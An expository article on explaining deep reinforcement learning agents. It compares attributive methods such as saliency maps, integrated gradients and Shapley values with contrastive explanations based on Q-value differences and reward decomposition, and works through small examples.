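# Attributive and contrastive explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents: what each can show and what each misses

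## What an agent's predicted values say, and two ways to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with many layers, and researchers have applied it to games, robotics, driving and healthcare. These networks have too many parameters for anyone to find the reasons for a decision by inspecting them, so researchers in explainable reinforcement learning look for other ways to explain what agents do. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and reports that researchers have not agreed on how to sort them.

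Explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents are often attributive or contrastive. An attributive explanation divides credit for a network's output among the features of its input. A contrastive explanation gives the reason an agent chose one action rather than another. If an agent works by predicting future reward, both kinds can start from those predictions. Much of the confusion between the two comes from an imprecise understanding of what the predictions are.

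### States, rewards and values

At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*. The environment then returns a number, the reward *r*, and the next state. In a driving task, the state might be a camera image and a speed reading, the actions steering left or right, and the reward a small positive number for progress and a large negative one for a crash. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

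The agent's goal is a large total reward over the whole run, which researchers call the return. They usually discount rewards that lie further off by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds three quantities on this sum:

- The state value, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it follows its policy.
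- The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action *a*, whether or not the policy favours that action, and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s). *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes it as a relative measure of the importance of each action.

The state value V(s) is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. When we subtract one action's advantage from another's, V(s) cancels, so the gap between two actions is the same in advantages as in Q-values. If an agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value and the chosen action's advantage is zero in every state. There is no point in explaining that zero, but the negative advantages of the actions the agent didn't take are informative.

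A Q-value also combines all the reward the agent can expect from now on into one number, so a value of 12 could mean steady small gains or a large prize with some risk of a crash. That number is an estimate. In Q-learning, the standard way to train such a network, each update moves Q(s,a) toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, which the network also estimates.

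### From values to actions

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, an agent for seven Atari video games. The network takes a stack of four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, and has one output unit for each action. It therefore computes all the Q-values in one pass, whereas some earlier designs took the action as a second input and needed a separate pass for each one. If a game has six actions, the network returns six Q-values and the agent takes the action with the largest, as described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

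The one exception is that the agent sometimes picks an action at random to keep trying new things, most simply with a small fixed probability ε. The Q-values do not explain such an action, so the right answer to "why Left?" is then that the agent picked Left at random.

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, an actor-critic agent that has no Q-values. Its network typically has two outputs on top of shared layers. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic gives a single value for the state, V(s). During training, A3C estimates the advantage of an action it has taken by adding the rewards of the next few steps to the critic's value for the state it then reaches, and subtracting the critic's value for the state it started from. It makes no such estimate for actions it did not take.

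The probabilities such an agent assigns to Left and Right, say 0.7 and 0.2, show how strongly its policy favors Left, but not how much more reward Left should bring. Some actor-critic agents do learn an advantage for each action, as Murphy notes, and the difference between those advantages estimates the extra reward.

### Target and source

Philosophers of science have long distinguished the thing to be explained from the information that explains it. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) call these the explanation target and the explanation source. They repeat earlier critics' warning that researchers often propose explanation methods without stating what the methods explain. Two methods can then disagree simply because they explain different things.

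An attributive explanation divides credit among the input features for any number the network produces. A contrastive explanation accounts for the difference between what happened and some alternative, and it can use input features or something else to do so.

The terms for that difference come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who in 1990 called the event that occurred the fact and the alternative that did not the foil. Tim Miller's 2017 survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, introduced many AI researchers to the terms. He uses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, the explainer must cite a cause of the fact, one that has no counterpart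 in the history of the foil's not happening.

An explanation can be both attributive and contrastive, as an example in Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) shows. An image classifier labels a bird a crow. A good attribution for that label would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Most of these features don't help explain why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie", because a magpie has a beak and feathers too. A useful answer to that question still cites visible features, but only ones that distinguish the two birds, such as the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

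Reward components are meaningful parts of the reward, such as a crash penalty. An agent with Q-values can predict the total for each component separately.

| Target | Source: input features | Source: reward components | Source: predicted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Q-value | Attributive: which features raise or lower the value of Left? | How much of Left's value comes from each part of the reward? | What does the agent expect to follow if it goes Left? |
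| Difference between two Q-values | Attributive and contrastive: which features favour Left over Right? | Contrastive: on which parts of the reward does Left beat Right? | Contrastive: how do the expected futures after Left and Right differ? |

Philosophers disagree about whether contrastive questions are a distinct kind. As Miller recounts, Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering the second question requires full accounts of both P and not-Q, which is more than the person asking wants. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some questions have no foil and come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. There seems to be no need to settle this dispute here. "Why does the agent expect so much from going Left?" is a sensible question about one Q-value, and it differs from asking why the agent prefers Left.

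### A worked example

Take a vehicle whose network reads two features. Fuel is 1 for a full tank and 0 for an empty one. Obstacle is 1 when something blocks the right side of the road, −1 when something blocks the left, and 0 when the road is clear. Suppose, for illustration, that the network has learned these values:

Q(Left) = 10·fuel + 2·obstacle

Q(Right) = 10·fuel − 2·obstacle

The tank is full and the obstacle is on the right, so both features equal 1. The Q-values are 12 and 8, and the vehicle goes Left.

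An attribution needs a baseline, a reference input to measure from. Here the baseline sets both features to 0, which makes both Q-values 0. Raising fuel from 0 to 1 adds 10 to Q(Left), and raising obstacle from 0 to 1 adds 2, in either order. Fuel therefore accounts for 10 of the 12 points in Q(Left). Well-known attribution methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same split, because the formula only adds its terms. If we highlighted each input in a picture according to its credit, the fuel gauge would stand out and the obstacle would be faint.

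Now take the preference as the target:

Q(Left) − Q(Right) = 4·obstacle

The obstacle accounts for all of the agent's 4-point preference for Left, and fuel accounts for none of it. We can check this by emptying the tank. The Q-values fall to 2 and −2, so Left's is still higher by 4. If we instead keep the tank full and clear the road, both values are 10 and the agent has no preference.

The first attribution correctly explains why Left is worth 12 here when it would be worth 0 at the baseline, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the reason for going Left. To find that reason, the reader needs the attributions for both actions and can subtract the other action's from Left's, since (10, 2) minus (10, −2) is (0, 4).

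Real networks rarely add up their inputs this simply, and when they don't, the credit each input gets depends on the attribution method and the baseline. The pattern should still be common, because many features of a state, such as the time left in a game or the number of lives remaining, can raise or lower the values of all actions by similar amounts.

### Changing the action or changing the state

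A contrast between actions compares different actions in the same state. A counterfactual state is a slightly different state in which the agent, with its policy unchanged, would act differently. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to supervised learning, where a typical user has been refused a loan and wants to know what change to the application would have led to approval. The equivalent question for an agent is how the features of the state would have to differ for it to choose action *a*′ instead of *a*.

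Moving the obstacle to the left changes the vehicle's decision. With fuel still at 1 and the obstacle at −1, the Q-values become 8 and 12, and the vehicle goes Right. Changing the fuel level alone would not have that effect. The counterfactual state shows where the decision flips, but the size of the original preference has to come from the 4-point difference between the original Q-values, which doesn't show how near the vehicle was to a flip.

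Authors do not use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" consistently. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) both distinguish contrastive from counterfactual explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) calls a method counterfactual if it generates a similar state in which the agent would take a different action. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word for alternative actions that would have led to better outcomes. Gajcin and Dusparic list being contrastive among the virtues of counterfactuals, because a counterfactual compares a real case with an imagined one.

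A method can also combine the two. The one in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) answers "why not action *b*?" by finding a state in which a decision tree would have predicted *b*, then comparing the causal chain for *b* with the chain for the action the agent took. For any method with either label, the safest check is whether it varies the action or the state.

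### One decision or many, and two tests

The explanation of the vehicle so far is local, meaning that it covers one state. A global explanation describes a policy across many states. The toy formulas give both, because the preference is 4·obstacle in every state the vehicle can meet. A deep network has no such short formula, and an explanation that holds in one state may fail in the next. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and counted 105 papers that explain single actions and 192 that explain whole policies.

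An explanation of either scope can be judged on its faithfulness and its usefulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what the agent's computation depends on. Usefulness is whether it helps a person do something better, such as predict the next action or find a fault. An explanation can be faithful without being useful, or useful without being faithful. Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision was good but need not describe how the system reached it. It adds that a convincing account may be better than the true cause at winning a person's trust. For example, a passenger might accept that the vehicle went Left because the surface was smoother there, although the network receives no data about the road surface.

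The opposite failure, an explanation that is faithful but unhelpful, is just as easy to produce. A DQN's input holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values, and an exact list of the credit due to each could be perfectly faithful without helping the reader understand the agent. For comparing explanations that take different forms, Rachum and colleagues recommend user studies with objective measures of success. In the vehicle example, one such measure is whether people who see the faithful attribution for Q(Left), with its 10 points for fuel, can predict what the vehicle would do with an empty tank. Anyone who takes the attribution as the reason for the turn may well expect the vehicle to stop going Left, when it would in fact still go Left.

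## Crediting the inputs for a predicted value

We could read the credits for the vehicle directly from its two formulas. For a deep network, attribution methods find the credits by computing gradients or by changing the input and running the network again. Much of their appeal is that they work on an agent that has already been trained. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) wanted explanations that come directly from the original policy and that people without a background in machine learning can follow. Some earlier methods depended on hand-designed features, which are impractical for an agent that learns from raw pixels. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) object to replacing the agent with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, because the simpler model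 may not behave like the agent. Attribution also doesn't require a reward that splits into meaningful parts.

The best argument for attribution is that it can expose an agent's dependence on the wrong cue. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, but the agents were bad at avoiding ghosts. The researchers drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps showed that several partly trained agents responded to the corridors of the maze and not to the ghosts or Pac-Man. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that an agent received zero when a ghost caught it, which was probably too weak a signal for it to learn that ghosts are dangerous. They did not change the reward and retrain the agent, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

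Engineers could use attributions in the same way to check whether a controller depends on a sensor that often fails, or to choose which features to drop from a later version. Beechey and colleagues list earlier work that applied one attribution method, Shapley values, to agents for traffic signals, power-grid emergencies, drone navigation and docking.

### Gradients and blurred patches

The simplest attribution method is gradient saliency. For an output f(x), such as a Q-value or a state value, the score of feature *i* is

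∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the features. For the vehicle's Q(Left), they are 10 for fuel and 2 for obstacle.

A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the inputs. Suppose extra fuel stops mattering once the tank is half full, so that fuel adds min(20·fuel, 10) to the value. With a full tank, the gradient for fuel is 0, even though emptying the tank would lower the value by 10. For images, the map can also be hard to interpret because, as Greydanus and colleagues explain, changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any realistic image.

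Their own method measures what happens when one part of the picture becomes less clear. They trained A3C agents, which have one output for the policy and another for the state value V(s), on frames of 80 by 80 pixels. The method has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy *A* of the current frame *I*.
2. Choose a location and build a mask *M* that is largest there and fades toward 0 around it.
3. Mix the two images into I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This is the original frame with one blurred patch.
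4. Run the network on *I* and on *I*′ and compare the outputs.

The location then gets one score for the policy and one for the value:

S(policy) = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S(value) = ½(V(I) − V(I′))²

Here *u* is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network turns into probabilities. The researchers repeated the steps at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 patches per frame. They chose a blur because it removes information, such as the exact position of a ball, without adding new edges to the picture as a grey square would.

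Both formulas square the change, so the map doesn't show whether blurring a region raised or lowered the output. A region scores 2 whether blurring it moves V from 3 to 1 or from 3 to 5. The policy score can also be positive when the policy hasn't changed. If a blur raises every action's raw score by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the region still scores 0.5 for each action. SARFA, a later method, tries to exclude such changes.

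The maps did change the researchers' minds about one agent, which beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But the maps showed that while the ball approached, blurring anything except the agent's own paddle, even the ball, had little effect on the agent's outputs. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because the game was fully deterministic.

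The map doesn't fully support that conclusion. The method blurs only the current frame, and this network also has a memory of earlier frames, which could still indicate where the ball was. The map shows that the newest image of the ball mattered little at that moment, but the ball's position may still have mattered.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which deals with the full-tank problem by collecting gradients over a range of inputs. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The credit for feature *i* is its total change along the line multiplied by its average gradient:

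IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the fuel example, the gradient is 20 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 10. Multiplying that average by the increase in fuel, which is 1, gives fuel the correct credit of 10 points.

The method's main attraction is a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The credits add up exactly to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that this property gives meaning to a credit's size and sign. A credit of −3 means that the feature accounts for a 3-point fall from the baseline output, whereas the blur scores have no such unit.

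Integrated gradients also satisfies several other axioms, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) sets out. Under sensitivity, if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get some credit. The plain gradient failed this axiom in the full-tank example. The dummy axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never affects the output. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same credits, even if they are built differently. Linearity requires that if an output is a weighted sum of other outputs, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.

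The user still has to choose the baseline. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that if the output at the baseline is close to zero, the credits divide up the output itself. This is often easy to arrange for an image classifier, which can give a black image almost no chance of being a crow. There is no reason to expect a value network to predict zero reward for a black screen, so with an agent the credits usually explain the difference between the current frame's value and the black frame's.

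The choice of baseline can greatly change how much credit each feature gets when features interact. Suppose a vehicle earns 10 points only if it has fuel and the road is clear, so its value is 10·fuel·clear. In the present state, both features equal 1. Against a baseline of no fuel and a blocked road, fuel and the clear road get 5 points each. Against a baseline of no fuel and a clear road, fuel gets all 10. Both answers are correct, because each accounts for the difference between the present state and a different baseline.

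The straight line from the baseline to the input can also pass through inputs that do not exist. A half-darkened game frame is still an image, but a tic-tac-toe square cannot be halfway between empty and marked with an X. The integral can still be computed because the network accepts any numbers, but the result depends on how the network behaves on boards absent from its training data.

### Shapley values

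Shapley values avoid the halfway states by treating each feature as either present or missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's payoff among its members. Beechey and colleagues illustrate them with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A vote passes with a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it and none can pass it alone. If the parties join in a random order, the second to join always creates the majority, and each party is second in a third of the orders. Each party, including the one with 2 seats, therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3.

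For a network, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. Let F be the set of all *n* features, and let v(C) be the output when only the features in the subset C are present. The credit for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what the feature adds when it joins C. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before it. Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the payoff that satisfies four axioms:

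- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(F) − v(∅), the output with every feature present minus the output with none.
- **Linearity:** if one game is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal credit.
- **Nullity:** a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets no credit.

Efficiency is another name for completeness, and nullity corresponds to the dummy axiom, but Shapley values and integrated gradients can still disagree. For example, they differ for the function *x*·*y*² when both features equal 1 and both baselines are 0. Changing either feature alone from its baseline leaves the output at 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to *x* and ⅔ to *y* because it also uses the function's slope between the baseline and the input, which is steeper in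 *y*.

Such disagreements are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two methods' explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. For Shapley values, the most consequential choice is often how to handle a missing feature.

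### What it means for a feature to be missing

A network needs a complete input, so it has no output for a state with half its features missing. Someone has to define v(C). Sarpong and Commey describe three common definitions:

- **Single reference:** fill each gap with a fixed baseline value and run the network once.
- **Marginal:** fill the gaps with values drawn from the data without regard to the known features, and average the outputs: v(C) = E[f(x_C, X_rest)].
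- **Conditional:** average the outputs over complete inputs that agree with the known features: v(C) = E[f(X) | X_C = x_C].

The marginal and conditional definitions agree in general only if the features are independent. Beechey and colleagues show how they can differ using the function f(X₁, X₂) = X₁, which ignores its second input. Suppose X₁ is a camera that reports 1 for an obstacle and 0 for none, and X₂ is a radar that always reports the same value. Each reads 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. When both read 1, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

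Suppose first that the two sensors always agree. Under the conditional definition, either reading reveals the other, so v is 1 when either sensor is present. Whichever sensor comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 on average. Under the marginal definition, the radar reading isn't used to infer the camera reading, so v stays at 0.5 when only the radar is present, and the camera gets the full 0.5. The next table adds two weaker degrees of agreement.

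| How often the sensors agree | Conditional: camera | Conditional: radar | Marginal: camera | Marginal: radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The function is the same in every row. An engineer who wants to know whether unplugging the radar would change the vehicle's behavior needs the marginal credits, because the conditional credits would wrongly suggest that the radar matters. The conditional credits measure how much each reading helps someone predict the output.

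Beechey and colleagues nevertheless prefer the conditional definition for agents. Independent draws can produce impossible states, such as a tic-tac-toe board with seven crosses and no noughts, and they argue that a policy's response to such a state has no useful interpretation. They also think the requirement that unused features get zero credit is less important, since many machine learning models use all of their inputs. This last point seems weak to me as a general defence, because a network can be connected to every input and still depend very little on some of them.

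They also considered other definitions. One trains a separate policy for each subset of features, but those policies might not resemble the original. Another replaces each missing feature with a placeholder, but the agent was never trained to interpret the placeholder.

For an agent, the conditional definition averages over the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Two features may therefore be correlated only because of the route the agent takes.

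### Behaviour, performance and value estimation

Beechey and colleagues separate three targets that earlier uses of Shapley values had often run together:

- **Behaviour** is the probability that the agent takes a given action. If features are missing, it is the average probability of that action over the visited states that match the known features.
- **Performance** is the return the agent can actually expect from the state. If features are missing, the agent acts in this one state with the averaged probabilities just described, and follows its normal policy everywhere else.
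- **Value estimation** is the return that the agent, or an observer, predicts. If features are missing, it is the average prediction over the matching states, and the agent's actions do not change.

Their example is a vehicle that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. At the second, it points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. The vehicle loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. It makes half of its decisions at each junction.

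Start with the decision to turn right at the first junction. With neither feature known, the probability of turning right is 0.5, the average over the two junctions. The arrow alone is enough to identify the junction, and so is the distance alone, so either one raises the probability to 1. The credit for direction is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

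Distance gets 0.25 by the same calculation. Neither feature gets any credit for performance, because both turns at this junction reach the destination by equally long routes and the return is 8 whatever the vehicle does.

A wrong turn at the second junction greatly reduces the return. With neither feature known, the vehicle turns left only half the time, and its expected return is 4. With one or both known, it turns left every time and gets 9, so the performance credit for each feature is ½ × [(9 − 4) + (9 − 9)] = 2.5.

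With neither feature known, the predicted value is 8.5. Knowing either feature lowers it to 8 at the first junction and raises it to 9 at the second.

| Junction and target | Neither feature known | One known | Both known | Credit for direction | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First: performance | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
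| First: value estimate | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second: performance | 4 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second: value estimate | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The example separates the three targets well, but the 0.25 for distance does not show that the vehicle uses the distance. Beechey and colleagues also describe an agent that only follows the arrow and guesses if it has none, and for that agent they give direction 0.5 and distance 0. At the two junctions, it makes the same turns as an agent that can use either feature. The conditional definition uses only the states the vehicle visits, so it gives direction and distance 0.25 each for both agents. The paper first introduces the vehicle as one whose policy does not rely on the distances.

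The marginal definition would separate direction from distance. It would combine a right arrow with a distance of 2 miles, a sign this vehicle never encounters, and a policy that follows the arrow would still turn right. Direction would get a credit of 0.5 and distance would get none. But these credits would depend on how the policy responds to signs that don't exist on its route.

### What credit for a value estimate leaves out

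At the first junction, the right arrow gets +0.25 for the action and −0.25 for the value estimate. The negative number means that the arrow marks the junction with the lower predicted return, not that turning right is a bad choice.

The same thing happens in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. In one episode the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. The clue it gets back is that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves AB and BA, and the agent tries BA. The clue gets the most credit for the agent's choice and for its performance, but negative credit for the value estimate. A clue of zero correct letters would have revealed the code as BB, so the clue the agent received was relatively bad news. Someone who saw only the value attribution could easily think the clue had counted against guessing BA.

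In tic-tac-toe, the value attribution can be zero for every square, even when the agent must block a winning line. Beechey and colleagues give an example in which an optimal agent plays crosses against a perfect opponent. The performance attribution credits the opponent's noughts, as one would hope. The value attribution is zero everywhere because the agent always forces a draw, so the predicted return is the same in every state. Blocking keeps the draw and any other move loses, but the state value reflects only the moves the policy makes, so it doesn't account for the losses that other moves would lead to.

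In one of the paper's examples, though, the value credits do match the best action. An agent has two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each action the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 1 if the dice then total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6, the value credits are −0.22 for the 3 and 0.23 for the 6, and the agent re-rolls the 3. With two ones, each die gets −0.15 and the agent re-rolls both. In every state of the game, a die has negative credit exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

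The authors suggest that value attributions might therefore help to guide behaviour. I expect this to work mainly in games like this one, where each action replaces a particular feature and a low value of that feature is the reason to replace it. In tic-tac-toe, a player may need to place a cross because of where the noughts are, but the cross can't replace those noughts.

Several earlier studies ran SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, on an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues classify the results as value attributions under the marginal definition and warn against reading them as explanations of behaviour.

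Interpretations still need to be checked after choosing the right target. In a four-by-four version of Minesweeper, some unopened squares with mines under them got negative credit for performance. A natural guess is that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. The performance credits could not establish this, so the researchers computed a separate attribution for the probability of opening each square, which supported the guess. They also report that in a 2023 paper of their own, they accidentally swapped the credits for the *x* and *y* coordinates in a taxi game, and considered only some of the feature combinations behind the numbers when interpreting them.

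### The cost of exact credits

Computing an exact Shapley value requires v(C) for every subset C of the features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. The conditional definition also averages over states, so the computation for one explanation grows as 2ⁿ times the number of states. The small Minesweeper game, with 16 features, 65,536 subsets and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit of what can be computed exactly. A DQN's input, with 28,224 pixel values, is far beyond that limit.

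Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the credits instead. Their method, FastSVERL, uses two networks to explain behaviour. The first receives a state with some features hidden and learns to predict the action probability that the agent computes from the whole state. Many states look the same once features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average probability over those states, which is the conditional v(C).

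The second network receives a complete state and outputs a credit φ̂ᵢ for every feature. Its training reduces the error

| v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ |²

over many randomly chosen subsets, where the sum covers the features in C. The subsets come up in proportion to weights derived from the Shapley formula. A final correction spreads any remainder equally over the features so that the credits satisfy efficiency. Once training is complete, a single pass through the second network explains any state. Value estimates work in the same way. Performance needs one more network, which learns the returns that would follow if the agent lacked some features in one state.

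The researchers first tested the method where they could compute the right answers. In a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each of the networks used to explain performance. Errors in the first network carried over to the later ones. The researchers then varied the number of states and features separately in a grid world with many dimensions. The training needed to reach a fixed error grew roughly as a power of the number of states, while extra features made little difference when the number of states stayed the same. This is a large improvement over computation that doubles with each added feature.

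They also removed the need for the first network. Whenever v(C) is needed, the program picks one visited state that matches the known features and uses the agent's output there. Each sample is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time for behaviour explanations and matched the accuracy of training with exact values of v(C). It saved little time for performance explanations, because learning the returns takes most of the effort.

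Explanations can also go out of date while the agent is still learning. When Beechey and Şimşek updated the agent and the explaining networks together, the error in the explanations jumped whenever the agent improved suddenly. The error stayed relatively low when they updated the explaining networks 10 or 50 times for each update of the agent.

The largest tests used Mastermind games with 24, 30 and 36 features, the last of which has at least 280 billion states. For behaviour, the second network needed between about 710,000 and 780,000 updates in each game, with no clear increase as the games grew. But nobody can compute the exact credits in games this large, and a low training error only shows that the second network agrees with the first network's approximations. As a partial check, the researchers looked at a position from the largest game and found that guess slots the agent had not yet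 used got roughly zero credit. This supports the method's treatment of empty slots but can't confirm that it correctly divided the credit among the guesses and clues already on the board.

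## Contrasting two actions by what each is expected to bring

Suppose an attribution shows that a vehicle's decision to swerve depended on an obstacle. The vehicle may have swerved to avoid a crash or to save time, and the attribution could look the same in both cases. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* calls explanations of how an input affected an output "zero-order" because they don't indicate the agent's goal. A contrastive explanation can indicate the goal by comparing what the agent expects to happen if it swerves with what it expects if it drives on.

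Contrasting two actions also fits the way people ask for reasons. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes Hilton's view that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Its example is a vehicle that, to save time, drove down road A rather than another route. Highlighting part of a camera image would not convey that reason.

The agent's choice also depends only on differences between actions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) states as a lemma that adding the same constant to every action's predicted value changes neither the best action nor the gap between any two actions. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) extends the idea from reward to future events in general, treating two predictive models as equivalent for making decisions if the difference between them is the same for every action. If rain is coming whichever road the vehicle takes, a model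 can leave out the rain and still rank the roads correctly. It only needs to keep events whose likelihood depends on the action.

However, a contrast that shows only how two actions differ doesn't show how good either of them is. Left beats Right by 3 points whether their values are 12 and 9 or −90 and −93. An engineer who wants to know whether the vehicle is in trouble needs the values themselves.

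Contrasts are most useful for showing what an agent gives up to get something else. An engineer can check whether a vehicle accepts a higher crash risk to save a little fuel, or whether an agent that lost a game had misjudged which threat mattered more. A saliency map can't show such trade-offs, because it has no separate entries for fuel and safety.

### One Q-value for each part of the reward

Many reward functions are sums of several components. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, whose reward combines more than ten types, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the sum, but in reward decomposition the agent receives each component separately and learns to predict its future total. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive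 Programs via Reward Decomposition*, had already trained a separate Q-function for each type of reward in a game that combined rewards for fruit with a penalty for lightning.

Let R_c be the reward for component *c*, and let Q_c(s,a) be the Q-value for that component alone. Then

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

where both sums run over the components. The second equation holds because all the components come from the same future, the one that follows from *a* and the agent's policy. A training method has to respect this. After each step, the one that Juozapaitis and colleagues use, decomposed reward Q-learning or drQ, first finds the action with the highest total in the next state *s*′:

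a⁺ = argmax Σ Q_c(s′,a′)

It then moves every component toward its own reward plus its own value for that shared action:

r_c + γQ_c(s′,a⁺)

In an earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), each component uses the next action that is best for it alone. Suppose the next state offers gold worth 10 on one path and treasure worth 15 on another, and the agent can take only one path. HRA's gold component predicts 10 and its treasure component predicts 15, for a total of 25 that no policy can obtain. With drQ, the components share the same next action, which here is the path to the treasure, so the gold component predicts 0 and the total is 15.

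Another alternative, a version of the older algorithm SARSA, uses the action the agent takes next during training. That action is sometimes random, so the components describe an agent that still explores, although engineers usually switch exploration off once training ends. Beside a cliff, for example, the cliff component could include penalties for random falls that the trained agent would never have. Training with less exploration doesn't solve this, because the agent then gets too little experience of the actions it doesn't prefer, and contrasting two actions requires accurate values for both.

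Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that if drQ stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough, each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The usual Q-learning proof covers only the total, because early in training a component's target can change whenever the shared action changes. They showed that the updates settle down after a finite number of steps. Their proof does not cover neural networks, so they tested a deep version, drDQN, in a grid world small enough for them to compute the correct values.

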